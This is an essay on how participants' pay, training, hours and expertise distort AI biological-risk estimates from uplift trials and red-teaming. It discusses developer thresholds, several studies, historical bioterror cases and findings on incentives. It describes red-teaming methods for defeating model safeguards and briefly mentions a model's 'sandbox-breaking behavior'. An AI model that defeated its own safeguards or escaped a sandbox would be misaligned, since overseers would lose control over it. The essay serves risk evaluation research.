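# How participants' pay, training, time and expertise affect AI risk estimates from uplift trials and red-teaming

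## What uplift trials and red-teaming measure, and who takes part

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In red-teaming, testers try to make an AI system produce harmful output or break its rules. AI developers, research institutes and governments use both methods to judge the risk from a new system, usually a large language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. They want to know whether the system would help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether that person could get past its safeguards.

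Uplift trials and red-teaming both need human participants. The people whose behaviour matters most, such as terrorists or the staff of a secret weapons programme, are not available to study, so researchers use students, scientists, freelance workers and professional security testers instead. These participants work for a set number of hours, with whatever training they already have or the researchers provide, and their pay may be tied to how well they do. The results therefore depend on the participants as well as the AI system. Bored undergraduates using a capable system could get the same score as keen specialists using a poor one.

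### How an uplift trial works

Researchers begin with a task whose result they can score, such as a written plan, a piece of working software or a harmless laboratory procedure. They recruit participants, sometimes screening them to select or exclude people with certain training, and randomly assign them to groups, called arms. The AI arm uses the AI system, while the control arm works without it, usually with only the internet. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026), an interview study of people who run such trials, reports that some trials also let the control arm consult human experts or use other software. Everyone gets the same task and deadline, and graders score the results, preferably without knowing who had which tools. Participants always know whether they are using the AI system, and their expectations of AI may affect how they work.

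Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference between the arms to the AI system, because nothing else separates the two groups apart from chance. If *a* is the share of the AI arm that succeeds and *c* is the share of the control arm that succeeds, uplift is either the difference *a* − *c* or the ratio *a* / *c*. In an imaginary trial with 55 people in each arm, 11 people in the control arm succeed (20%) and 22 in the AI arm succeed (40%), so uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 2. If the participants had less training and only 2% succeeded unaided, the same 20-point difference would give a ratio of 11. Among specialists who succeed 60% of the time unaided, it would give a ratio of about 1.3. The choice of participants can therefore change one measure of uplift greatly without changing the other.

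Chance can strongly affect the result of a trial this size. The 95% confidence interval around those 20 points runs from about 3 to about 37, so the imaginary trial is compatible with an AI system that hardly helps and with one that nearly triples the success rate. Its p-value is about 0.02, which meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the 0.005 threshold for novel causal claims in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field.

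The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute tied it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, with no human participants. The word suggests a gain, but some trials find none. Here, uplift means the change, positive or negative, in human performance on a task caused by access to an AI system.

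### How red-teaming works

Testers in a red-teaming exercise get access to an AI system, a description of what counts as a failure, and a set period in which to cause one. The failure might be a dangerous answer that the system should refuse to give, or an action it is not permitted to take. Testers try different approaches and submit whatever works, and a judge or an automatic grader confirms it. The organiser reports the number of failures per hour of work or the share of attempts that succeeded. If there is a reward for a particular failure, the only result may be whether anyone claimed it.

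Two testers can find failures in the same AI system at the same hourly rate but have different success rates per attempt. Suppose one tester tries 200 quick prompts in ten hours, another tries 10 elaborate prompts in the same time, and each finds four failures. Both find 0.4 failures an hour, but the first succeeds on 2% of attempts and the second on 40%.

Red-teaming seldom has a control arm, a second group that does the same work under another condition. Paskov and colleagues note that red-teaming often lacks the structure for a reliable causal estimate. Without a control arm, an organiser cannot tell from a low count of problems alone whether the system is robust or the team is weak.

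### Pay, training, hours and screening

Organisers of uplift trials and red-teaming exercises have to decide how to pay participants. The forms of pay differ most in how much a participant earns for working hard without success.

| Form of pay | What triggers it | Earnings after twenty hours without a success |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | Time worked or attendance | Full pay |
| Completion bonus, on top of flat pay | Staying to the end of the study | Full pay and the bonus |
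| Performance pay | Each success, or a higher score | The fixed part only, if there is one |
| Prize | Ranking above the other participants | Nothing, unless the others did worse |
| Bounty | Being first to report a specified kind of failure | Nothing |

Flat pay compensates participants for their time, regardless of effort. A bounty pays only for findings, so a good tester who expects to find nothing may spend the time on something else. A completion bonus is meant to stop participants from dropping out. If more struggling participants quit the control arm than the other arm, the people who remain in the two arms are no longer alike, which can make the trial's results unreliable. Participants' stakes include money and, for some, their reputation or their interest in the problem.

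Researchers need to measure participants' training in the field of the task separately from their skill with AI, because a person can have either without the other. A microbiologist, for example, may know the laboratory well but have little idea how to get a useful answer from a chatbot. "Novice" and "expert" refer here only to training in the field of the task. Researchers can raise either field knowledge or AI skill with a course before the trial, or test for it and recruit accordingly.

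Participants get anywhere from an afternoon to several months. Longer studies come closer to what a determined person would do, but Paskov and colleagues describe two drawbacks. The developer may change the model during the study, and members of the control arm have more opportunity to use AI against the rules, which researchers call contamination. Readers of a published result often cannot tell how long participants had. One interviewee complained of developers' reports on their models: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

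### The people named in the developers' thresholds

These numbers matter because developers have promised to act on what they learn. Both companies have published policies with capability thresholds, which describe what an AI system would have to be able to do before stronger safeguards become necessary. Each threshold for biological and chemical weapons also describes the person the AI system would be helping.

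Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July 2026, has two such thresholds. The one for non-novel weapons is met if an AI system can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

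The threshold for novel weapons concerns a different sort of person. An AI system meets it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic explains this as a well-resourced team using the model to do work, from design through to deployment, for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (hundreds, for example). Anthropic describes a well-resourced team as something like a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top international universities.

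OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April, sets similar thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, connected to equipment, it can complete the whole cycle of making a biological threat with no human involved. A High model needs robust safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording may change, since OpenAI has been rewriting the framework, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

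OpenAI's framework defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is close to Anthropic's science graduate. Press accounts have blurred the difference between this novice and a layperson. When OpenAI's executives said in June 2025 that they expected coming models to reach the High level, Fortune (2025) referred to people with no scientific background at all. A trial that recruits biology students would match the thresholds as written, while one that recruits from the general public would test a different claim.

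A threshold may also use a different baseline from a trial. OpenAI measures assistance against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives, as an example baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The control arm of a trial run today has today's internet, where an ordinary search can return an answer written by AI. It will probably do better than the policy's baseline, so the measured uplift will be smaller than the uplift the policy refers to. Anthropic's threshold is even harder to test because it concerns whether AI can substitute for a specialist. A standard trial compares teams with and without AI, but testing substitution requires a comparison with a team that has hired the specialist. That would take a third arm, made up of people almost nobody can recruit.

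In May 2026, Anthropic changed the person named in this threshold, which previously referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that the company revised the text "to better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification. It seems to go further, because it lowered the required harm from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and made the description of the missing expertise more exacting.

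Each determination therefore applies only to one model and one wording of the threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold as it was then worded. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment, lists among the reasons the model's poor judgment of how complex an experiment should be. Stronger models have followed, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two share one underlying model, and Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with safety filters that block most biology research tasks. The Critical designation that OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 is for cybersecurity. OpenAI called Astra the first model it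 had put at this level, which, taken at face value, means it had judged none of its earlier models Critical in biology.

None of these biological and chemical thresholds specifies a decisive figure, such as ten percentage points of uplift or one jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) per hundred hours. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. The companies instead use the figures to inform a judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic explains its reasoning in published Risk Reports. It lists red-teaming and bug bounties among its standing protections, and one of its goals is for its own red-teamers to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than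 all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. Whether it reaches that goal will depend partly on who joins those programmes.

If participants understate how much an AI system can help a capable person, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak, while overstating it leads to filters that block legitimate scientists. Anthropic's early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than its predecessor, and the company says this involved no loss of protection, which gives some idea of how far filters can be adjusted.

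### Who takes part in practice

The best available overview of the field comes from Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. They looked for interviewees in a review of published trials, asked each contact to suggest others, and approached 53 people in all. The interviews covered 16 separate studies, of which nine were public, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be released for proprietary or security reasons. Six studies were on biology and biological risk, the most common subject. Fifteen of the 16 were randomised trials with at least two arms.

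Seven of the studies dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse by an attacker. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, the size of the imaginary trial above. Only three studies had more than 1,000 participants. Most of the research teams used convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Randomly assigning participants makes the two arms of a trial comparable with each other, but it doesn't make the sample resemble a threat actor. The practitioners regard recruitment as one of their main difficulties.

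It is hard to judge how closely a convenience sample resembles real threat actors, because so little is known about them. Some of those that Anthropic has caught were trained professionals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that in September 2026 the company described scientists who had sought Claude's help with work that could have served biological weapons and had disguised its purpose. In one case Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body, though it admitted that it could not always tell such work from medical research. Such scientists already have the training, salary and months of time that a trial volunteer lacks.

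Of the 16 practitioners in the interview study, 14 worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company, although developers themselves run many of the tests they base their decisions on. The interviews are more than a year old. RAND first issued the study in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in a series of working papers that may not have gone through formal peer review. The study's descriptive figures cover the size, field and design of the 16 studies, but not participants' pay or hours worked.

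## Three views of how participants distort risk estimates

People who run or criticise uplift trials and red-teaming exercises agree that the choice of participants affects the result, but disagree about the direction. Some think ordinary volunteers make an AI system look safer than it is, because a real attacker would have more time, training and motivation. Others think skilled testers make it look more dangerous than it is, because they can get outputs from it that a novice could not. Some economists focus more on correcting the error than on its direction, and argue that organisers gain more from choosing and training participants well than from paying them by results.

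### Ordinary volunteers may understate the danger

Paskov and colleagues note that the people who stand in for attackers differ systematically from real adversaries in their motives, incentives and constraints. A student on an hourly wage loses very little when an experiment fails, while someone determined to cause mass casualties could repeat the failed step for months and seek help from anyone they could deceive.

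Much of the recent criticism responds to a single trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Participants with AI were no more likely to finish the main sequence than participants with only the internet. Critics say this does not show that the AI systems carried little risk. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and were forbidden to study the tasks at home. They could read online forums but not post on them, and they could not use email or messaging apps. An attacker would ignore all of these limits. Participants also earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study protocol. Critics would have liked a substantial bonus for succeeding at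 the tasks, which an attacker would not need.

The critics also think that a trial on novices reveals the risk too late. When a model gets better at biology, the people who already know what to ask it benefit first. Somebody with partial training who is stuck on one problem can describe it and use the answer, but a complete beginner benefits only when the model can guide them through every step. If a developer strengthens its safeguards only after a trial shows novice uplift, its model will therefore have been helping more capable people for some time.

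The obvious reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions of others if given the chance. There would then be 300 potential attackers among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to produce the same number of successful attacks. The critics accept that there are more novices, but answer that measuring experts gives an earlier warning and that an expert's attempt would probably do more damage. A factor of 1,500 is also not absurd if a novice's chance of success is close to zero.

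People are also still learning to use AI, so a trial may understate what the same sort of participant could do later. Expert L, the only interviewee from an AI company in Paskov and colleagues' study, expected little uplift for a novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Expert A complained that readers of these studies confuse how well people use AI for a task today, which a trial measures, with how well they will use it over the next few years, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release a model.

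*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence that novices don't use all of a model's ability. Novices in the study worked on computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with AI did much better than those without it, but the AI models often did better still when they worked alone. In those cases the novice user lowered performance, and a more practised user might have lowered it less.

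### Two historical attackers

Critics of novice trials often cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the American anthrax letters of 2001. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts them as the only known non-state attempts to make and spread anthrax or an aerosolised biological weapon.

Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried to make biological weapons, on and off, between 1990 and 1993. The head of that programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult had millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons and kept trying after repeated failures. Critics are roughly right that people with graduate degrees led the programme, although Bleek mentions only the head's doctoral studies, not a completed doctorate.

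The programme seems to have harmed nobody. Most of the detail comes from interviews with cult members, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2011). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, blames the failure on bungling and a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. The head of the programme had studied viruses and had little feel for bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study came out (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He contrasted this with chemical weapons, where a person with suitable training can follow a recipe.

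The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department closed its investigation in February 2010, having found that Bruce Ivins planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had long researched anthrax at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, according to the 2008 official statement in beSpacific's *AP – US: Ivins solely responsible for anthrax attacks*. He died in July 2008. The authorities said they would probably have charged him, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, but no court tested the evidence.

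Both cases suggest that real attackers may have advanced training, but only Aum's suggests that AI would make such people more dangerous. If the government was right about Ivins, he already had the skill, the material and the laboratory, so a chatbot could have added little. Aum had money, persistence and some scientific education, but lacked particular skills. A trial on either novices or experienced anthrax researchers would reveal little about how much AI could help a group like that. It is also unclear whether AI can teach hands-on skill. In the Active Site trial, participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

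### Skilled testers may overstate what a novice could do

Hong and colleagues make the opposite argument about expertise to try to explain their own result. AI models score highly on biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, but they helped the trial's participants little. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and readers treat the scores as a forecast of how much AI would help a novice, who might never think to ask those questions.

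Expertise also matters after the first question. A trained biologist can see that part of an answer is wrong, keep the rest, and ask a precise follow-up. A novice may accept the whole answer and discover the mistake only when the experiment fails, and even then not know which step went wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has sped up the work of trained researchers in other studies but did little for the beginners in their own.

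Suppose a task has ten steps, the AI system gives a wrong answer at each step 10% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A novice who never notices a mistake succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An expert who corrects four out of five mistakes cuts the error rate to 2% a step and succeeds 82% of the time. An organiser who tested the system only with experts would greatly overestimate what a novice could do with it.

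The same reasoning applies to red-teaming. A professional who has broken many AI systems knows which approaches tend to work, and a coached or highly paid team may spend weeks on refinements that an amateur would never think of. Their success proves that somebody can defeat the safeguard, but not how many people could. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The testers ranged from lay participants and crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, to licensed professionals and security practitioners. They had between thirty minutes and two weeks, so the same number of failures means something quite different from one exercise to another.

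Hong and colleagues' explanation may suit the mid-2025 models they tested better than later ones. If the AI system in the imaginary task were wrong only one time in a hundred, the novice would succeed 90% of the time and the expert 98%, so spotting mistakes would matter much less. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also reports that novices with AI beat experts' scores on several benchmarks, which doesn't fit the explanation well. According to the same study, even experts are losing the ability to judge reliably whether a model's answers are good. However, the benchmark problems were done on a computer, and a novice in a laboratory also has to carry out the instructions by hand.

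### Recruitment and training may matter more than pay

If volunteers are less motivated than attackers, the natural remedy is to pay them for success. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a 2024 policy brief by the economists Rehse, Valet and Walter, proposes to improve red-teaming through market design, which means choosing rules and rewards so that people who pursue their own interest also serve the organiser's purpose. The European Union's AI Act had by then made adversarial testing compulsory for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, without clearly specifying how to do it.

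Their later experiments with online workers made them more cautious, and they concluded that recruiting skilled red-teamers matters more than designing incentives for weak ones. Higher pay can increase testers' effort without giving them the skills they lack, and red-teaming takes inventiveness and some understanding of how safeguards fail. Untrained testers tended to start with the obvious approach, such as using abusive language to provoke abuse, although indirect approaches worked better. A larger bonus might only make them try the obvious approach more often. Rehse and colleagues would teach people effective tactics before adjusting their pay.

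Performance pay can also distort the work, because an organiser can pay only for what it can measure. A fixed sum per failure encourages testers to find one easy weakness and report it repeatedly. A prize for the best result gives people who have fallen behind a reason to stop trying. Paying more for original findings may not prevent repetition. When the economists rewarded harmfulness and originality together, testers got less harmful output from the model and were no more original on average. The economists think pursuing two aims at once overloaded the testers. In an uplift trial, a bonus for success also gives the control arm a reason to use AI secretly.

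The conclusion about recruitment goes somewhat beyond what the experiments tested. Every participant could earn a performance bonus, so no group had flat pay, and the economists did not assign anyone to a training course. They inferred that skill is important because the better half of the testers produced nearly all the useful findings.

### Pay does not reproduce an attacker's motives

Researchers often use bonuses to make an experiment more like real life. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI and found that 36 mention using or varying incentives, largely for realism. Some researchers wanted participants to pay attention or perform well, and others wanted to "simulate stakes". In red-teaming, Feffer and colleagues found incentives ranging from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. A tester who responds to an appeal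 to AI safety has almost the opposite motive to an attacker, because the tester wants the weakness to be fixed.

A bonus can motivate participants, but they will sensibly give up when the likely reward no longer justifies the time. An attacker who believes in a cause may carry on, spend his savings, break the law and risk his health. No ethics board would let researchers encourage volunteers to do the same.

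Real attackers do not always work harder or better than volunteers. Bleek writes that short attention spans and neglect of technical problems hampered Aum's arms buying and biological work. In 1990 the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a police raid. The Active Site participants had a well-equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials or hide from anyone, and attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. They probably cared much less about the outcome than Aum's leaders did, but they may have worked more steadily.

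### Where the views are compatible

Hong and colleagues write that benchmarks may overestimate how useful AI is to untrained novices, while their own trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. Both can be true because a beginner and a practised user of the same chatbot are different threat actors. Hong and colleagues also warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

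*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) extends this to other kinds of attacker. Lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, but their lack of expertise and practical ability still limits them. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into action. Insiders can get round the checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, though a small improvement to a large programme could matter more in absolute terms. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately by user group and level of expertise.

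If both arguments about expertise are right, the likely errors look like this:

| Threat actor | Estimate from ordinary volunteers | Estimate from skilled testers |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice with little AI experience | About right on skill, uncertain on motive | Too high |
| Lone novice after years of using AI | Too low | Too high, unless the testers are skilled only in AI |
| Organised group with some training and money | Too low | Closer, if the testers' training is similar |
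| Specialist insider or state programme | Of little use | Closer on skill, but uplift may be small because the actor is already capable |

The developers' thresholds cover more than one of these rows. The novices in OpenAI's threshold and the science graduates in one of Anthropic's belong near the top. The team in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons belongs further down, and a trial on beginners provides almost no evidence about what such a team could do. A developer can therefore be right to worry that its estimates understate risk for one threshold and overstate it for another.

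Trials with novices still directly influence release decisions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a biological-weapons planning trial with 20 participants standing in for a novice threat actor. Half used the unreleased Beam model and half used an existing model, Kimi K3. The developer treated the result as one input to its judgement of how much risk Beam would add. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. Someone concerned only with novices could find this somewhat reassuring, although 20 people are too few to settle much. Someone worried about a trained group would say that the trial needed participants with training.

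### Where they conflict

The clearest disagreement is over whether pay changes performance on hard tasks. Critics of novice trials expect a large bonus for success to bring volunteers closer to their best possible performance, while Rehse and colleagues expect it to do little for people who lack the skill. If success depends mainly on ability, a volunteer's results on an hourly wage are a reasonable guide to how a more determined person with the same training would perform, and much of the criticism of wages no longer applies. But if volunteers would have succeeded more often by working harder, trials with flat pay miss some of those successes.

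Even if pay increases effort, uplift may stay the same. Suppose greater effort raises success from 5% to 15% in the control arm and from 10% to 20% in the AI arm. Uplift is still 5 percentage points, although the ratio of the success rates falls from 2 to about 1.3. If effort instead helps mostly when participants have an AI system to question, success might rise to only 7% in the control arm but to 25% in the AI arm, making uplift 18 points. The criticism of poorly motivated volunteers depends on something like the second case, because a threshold based on uplift concerns how much AI adds.

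It is also unclear whether experts gain more from AI than novices do. Hong and colleagues give good reasons to think experts use AI better, but better use does not guarantee greater uplift. In the imaginary ten-step task, suppose the novice succeeds 5% of the time without AI and the expert 70%. AI adds 30 points for the novice and only 12 for the expert. On a harder task, where the expert succeeds only 20% of the time without AI, it would add 62 points for the expert. The answer may therefore depend on the task. Uplift among experts is also difficult to measure because they differ so much from one another. One proposal is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that expert's two results.

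Finally, the three views lead to different interpretations of a failure to break a system. Suppose a team spends 100 hours on a safeguard and finds no way past it. Someone who thinks testers understate the danger will point out that an attacker could spend 1,000 hours. Someone who emphasizes experts' advantage over novices will be reassured about novices, provided the team was skilled. Rehse and colleagues' argument is a reason to ask who the testers were before considering their hours or the size of the reward.

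## What experimental economics found about pay and performance

Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether to pay participants in experiments for good results. Economists expect people to try harder and do better when a better result earns more money. Psychologists tend to think that volunteers already make a steady effort and that extra effort often fails to improve the result. Researchers have tested both ideas by giving people the same task at different rates of pay. These experiments are directly relevant to whether a bonus would change the results of a trial with volunteers, but they can't show how a terrorist would behave.

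### Smith's conditions for a useful reward

Vernon Smith, an economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2002, set out induced-value theory, his theory of paying for results, in *Experimental economics* (1976) and developed it in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). A volunteer who trades an imaginary good in a laboratory has no reason to care about the price. If the organiser converts the trading profit into cash, the volunteer has a reason to care, and the organiser knows what that reason is.

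Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides updated in 2026, summarises Smith's conditions. Three of them concern the reward:

- Monotonicity, which Smith called non-satiation: participants always prefer more of the reward to less.
- Salience: the reward depends on what participants do, and they understand how.
- Dominance: the reward is large enough to outweigh participants' other reasons for acting, such as a wish to avoid boredom or mental effort.

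Suppose a participant is looking for a fault in a computer program. Another hour of searching would raise the chance of finding it by 10 percentage points, and the participant would pay £8 to avoid that hour. With a £50 bonus for finding the fault, the hour is worth £5 on average (0.10 × £50) and the participant stops, but with a £100 bonus it is worth £10 and the participant carries on. Both bonuses are salient, but only the £100 bonus is dominant. Monotonicity would fail for a participant who wanted no more money, and that participant would ignore both bonuses.

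Flat hourly pay fails the salience condition, since participants earn the same whether or not they succeed. How hard they work then depends on their interest in the problem, their pride or their sense of duty to the researchers. An organiser who pays only by the hour therefore cannot tell whether someone failed for lack of ability or effort. The completion bonus in the Active Site trial did not solve this problem. Effort may still be high under hourly pay, because people who enjoy mental work are more likely to volunteer for experiments.

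Flat pay is common in studies of people working with AI. *Incentive-Tuning* found that nearly half of the papers that described participants' pay reported a fixed payment with no bonus. Economists almost never use flat pay in their experiments. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found no published experiment without performance pay.

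### What 74 experiments found

Camerer and Hogarth also examined whether the economists' custom was justified. They collected 74 studies that compared at least two levels of performance pay, counting no performance pay as a level. The collection was informal, combining studies they already knew with every article in four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998 that varied pay. They invited readers to treat their conclusions as conjectures.

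In Camerer and Hogarth's tables, the most common finding is that higher pay made no difference to average performance, with 27 results. Higher pay improved the average in 22 others and made it worse in nine. Another 16 results concern choices with no right answer, such as which gamble to take. Some studies appear more than once. The count probably understates the effect of pay, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest improvement, and Camerer and Hogarth did not pool the results statistically.

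The type of task is more informative than the overall count. These are some of the averages they report:

| Task and measure | No reward for results | Reward for results |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling puzzles (number completed) | 18.5 | 22.3 |
| Recalling items from a checklist (number correct) | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| Recognising items from the same checklist (number correct) | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Insight puzzle with a helpful clue (minutes taken) | 5.0 | 3.7 |
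| Insight puzzle without the clue (minutes taken) | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Rating company bonds unaided (number correct) | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| Rating company bonds with a scoring aid (number correct) | 6.38 | 6.04 |

Pay helped most with dull work and with tasks that required only attention. Libby and Lipe showed people 28 controls that an accountant might look for in an audit. Participants who were paid 10 cents an item, with a bonus for the top five, worked about three minutes longer. The extra time helped them recall items but hardly helped them recognise items they had seen before.

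The insight puzzle requires people to notice an unusual use for an ordinary object. In 1962, Glucksberg offered prizes to the fastest solvers. The prizes sped people up when a visual clue made the answer fairly plain, but slowed them down when there was no clue. Without the clue, 16 of the people offered prizes solved the puzzle, compared with 22 of those who weren't. McGraw and McCullers found a similar effect when they gave people nine problems that could be solved with one method and a tenth that needed another. Paid participants took 289 seconds on the tenth problem, while unpaid participants took 181. Camerer and Hogarth argue that money made people work harder at the approach they were already using, so they took longer to drop it.

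Ashton's bond-rating experiment is especially relevant to uplift because only some participants had a tool, a score that predicted each company's rating. Among people with no reward for accuracy, those with the score got 1.74 more ratings right than those without it. Among people competing for a prize, the difference was only 0.46, so performance pay reduced the tool's measured benefit by about three quarters. The prize had improved the unaided group's work and slightly worsened the aided group's. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen saw a similar decline when they gave students a formula for predicting which of their peers had won honours. They told the students that the formula was hard to beat, but those with money at stake used it less and did a little worse. In both experiments the aid was a simple formula, and the losses were small.

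Other reviews also found that the effect of pay depends on the type of task. According to Camerer and Hogarth, Jenkins and colleagues (1998) combined 47 studies from applied psychology, of which 41 measured how much people produced and only six measured how well they did it. Higher pay usually increased quantity but had a weak effect on quality. Bonner, Young and Hastie (1996) found that pay often improved performance on tasks that required little skill, such as spotting typing errors, but almost never on problem-solving. An uplift trial that tests whether a laboratory procedure worked measures something closer to quality than to quantity.

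Whether there is a reward seems to matter more than its size. Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing performance pay changed behaviour more often than multiplying it did. In one study of people copying data from questionnaires, people offered a bonus did better than those without one, but those offered five times the smallest bonus did no better than those offered the smallest.

Pay often reduced the spread of results even when it didn't change the average, probably because fewer participants gave careless answers. In one experiment on how people value a ticket, higher stakes halved the standard deviation. A reduction that large would help an uplift trial scored on a scale a great deal, since it gives the same precision as recruiting four times as many people. It would help red-teaming less, because one exceptional tester may find the only serious failure, and removing the worst performances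 doesn't improve the best one.

### Skill as capital, effort as labour

Camerer and Hogarth explain these mixed results by comparing a participant to a small business. Effort is the participant's labour, while skills, rules of thumb and experience with the task are capital. The task determines how much of each is needed. Pay can increase effort immediately, but it cannot add much capital during an experiment of one to three hours, because people build up skill over days or years.

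When a participant is searching for a fault in a program, another hour is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the amount by which the hour raises the chance of success, *B* is the bonus and *c* is the cost of the hour to the participant. The organiser can change *B* by offering a different bonus and *p* by providing training. For the participant above, *p* was 0.10 and a bonus of more than £80 was enough. A participant who knows little about programming might have a *p* of only 0.01 and, at the same *c*, would need more than £800. Even then, the extra hour would raise the chance of success by only one percentage point.

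This predicts that pay will do little at both extremes of difficulty. When a task is easy, nearly everyone already does well. Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska had people repeat strings of four digits with a small change to each digit, and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Higher pay widened the pupils but did not improve accuracy, which was already 88% at the lower rate. When a task is very hard, trying harder does not help. Samuelson and Bazerman asked people to bid for a company whose value only the seller knew, a notoriously difficult problem. Playing for real money did not change the typical bid.

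Between these extremes, pay should help the people who have the right ability. Awasthi and Pratt gave participants problems that commonly lead to errors of judgement, and paid some of them about $2.40 for each correct answer. The paid group spent 5.7 minutes on the problems and the unpaid group spent 4.2, but pay lowered the error rate only from 46% to 41%. Among people who had scored highly on a psychological test of perception, one rough measure of intelligence, pay lowered it from 44% to 21%. The others did not improve.

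Experience can also substitute for higher pay. Smith and Walker estimated that one earlier session of bidding in auctions made people's bids more consistent by about as much as a twenty-fold increase in pay. McKelvey and Ordeshook's results for committee voting imply that experience had the effect of a hundred-fold increase. Camerer and Hogarth guess that experience is equivalent to only two or three times the pay, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. They would still let economists publish experiments without performance pay if the participants were experienced. Rehse and colleagues similarly prioritize skill over larger rewards in red-teaming.

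People often fail to apply what they learned in training to a slightly different problem. In Kagel and Levin's experiments, bidders in three-person auctions gradually learned not to overpay. When the number of bidders rose to six, the danger of overpaying increased and they should have bid more cautiously, but they raised their bids. They had learned what worked with three people without understanding why. A short course before a risk study could have the same limitation if it taught participants a few successful examples.

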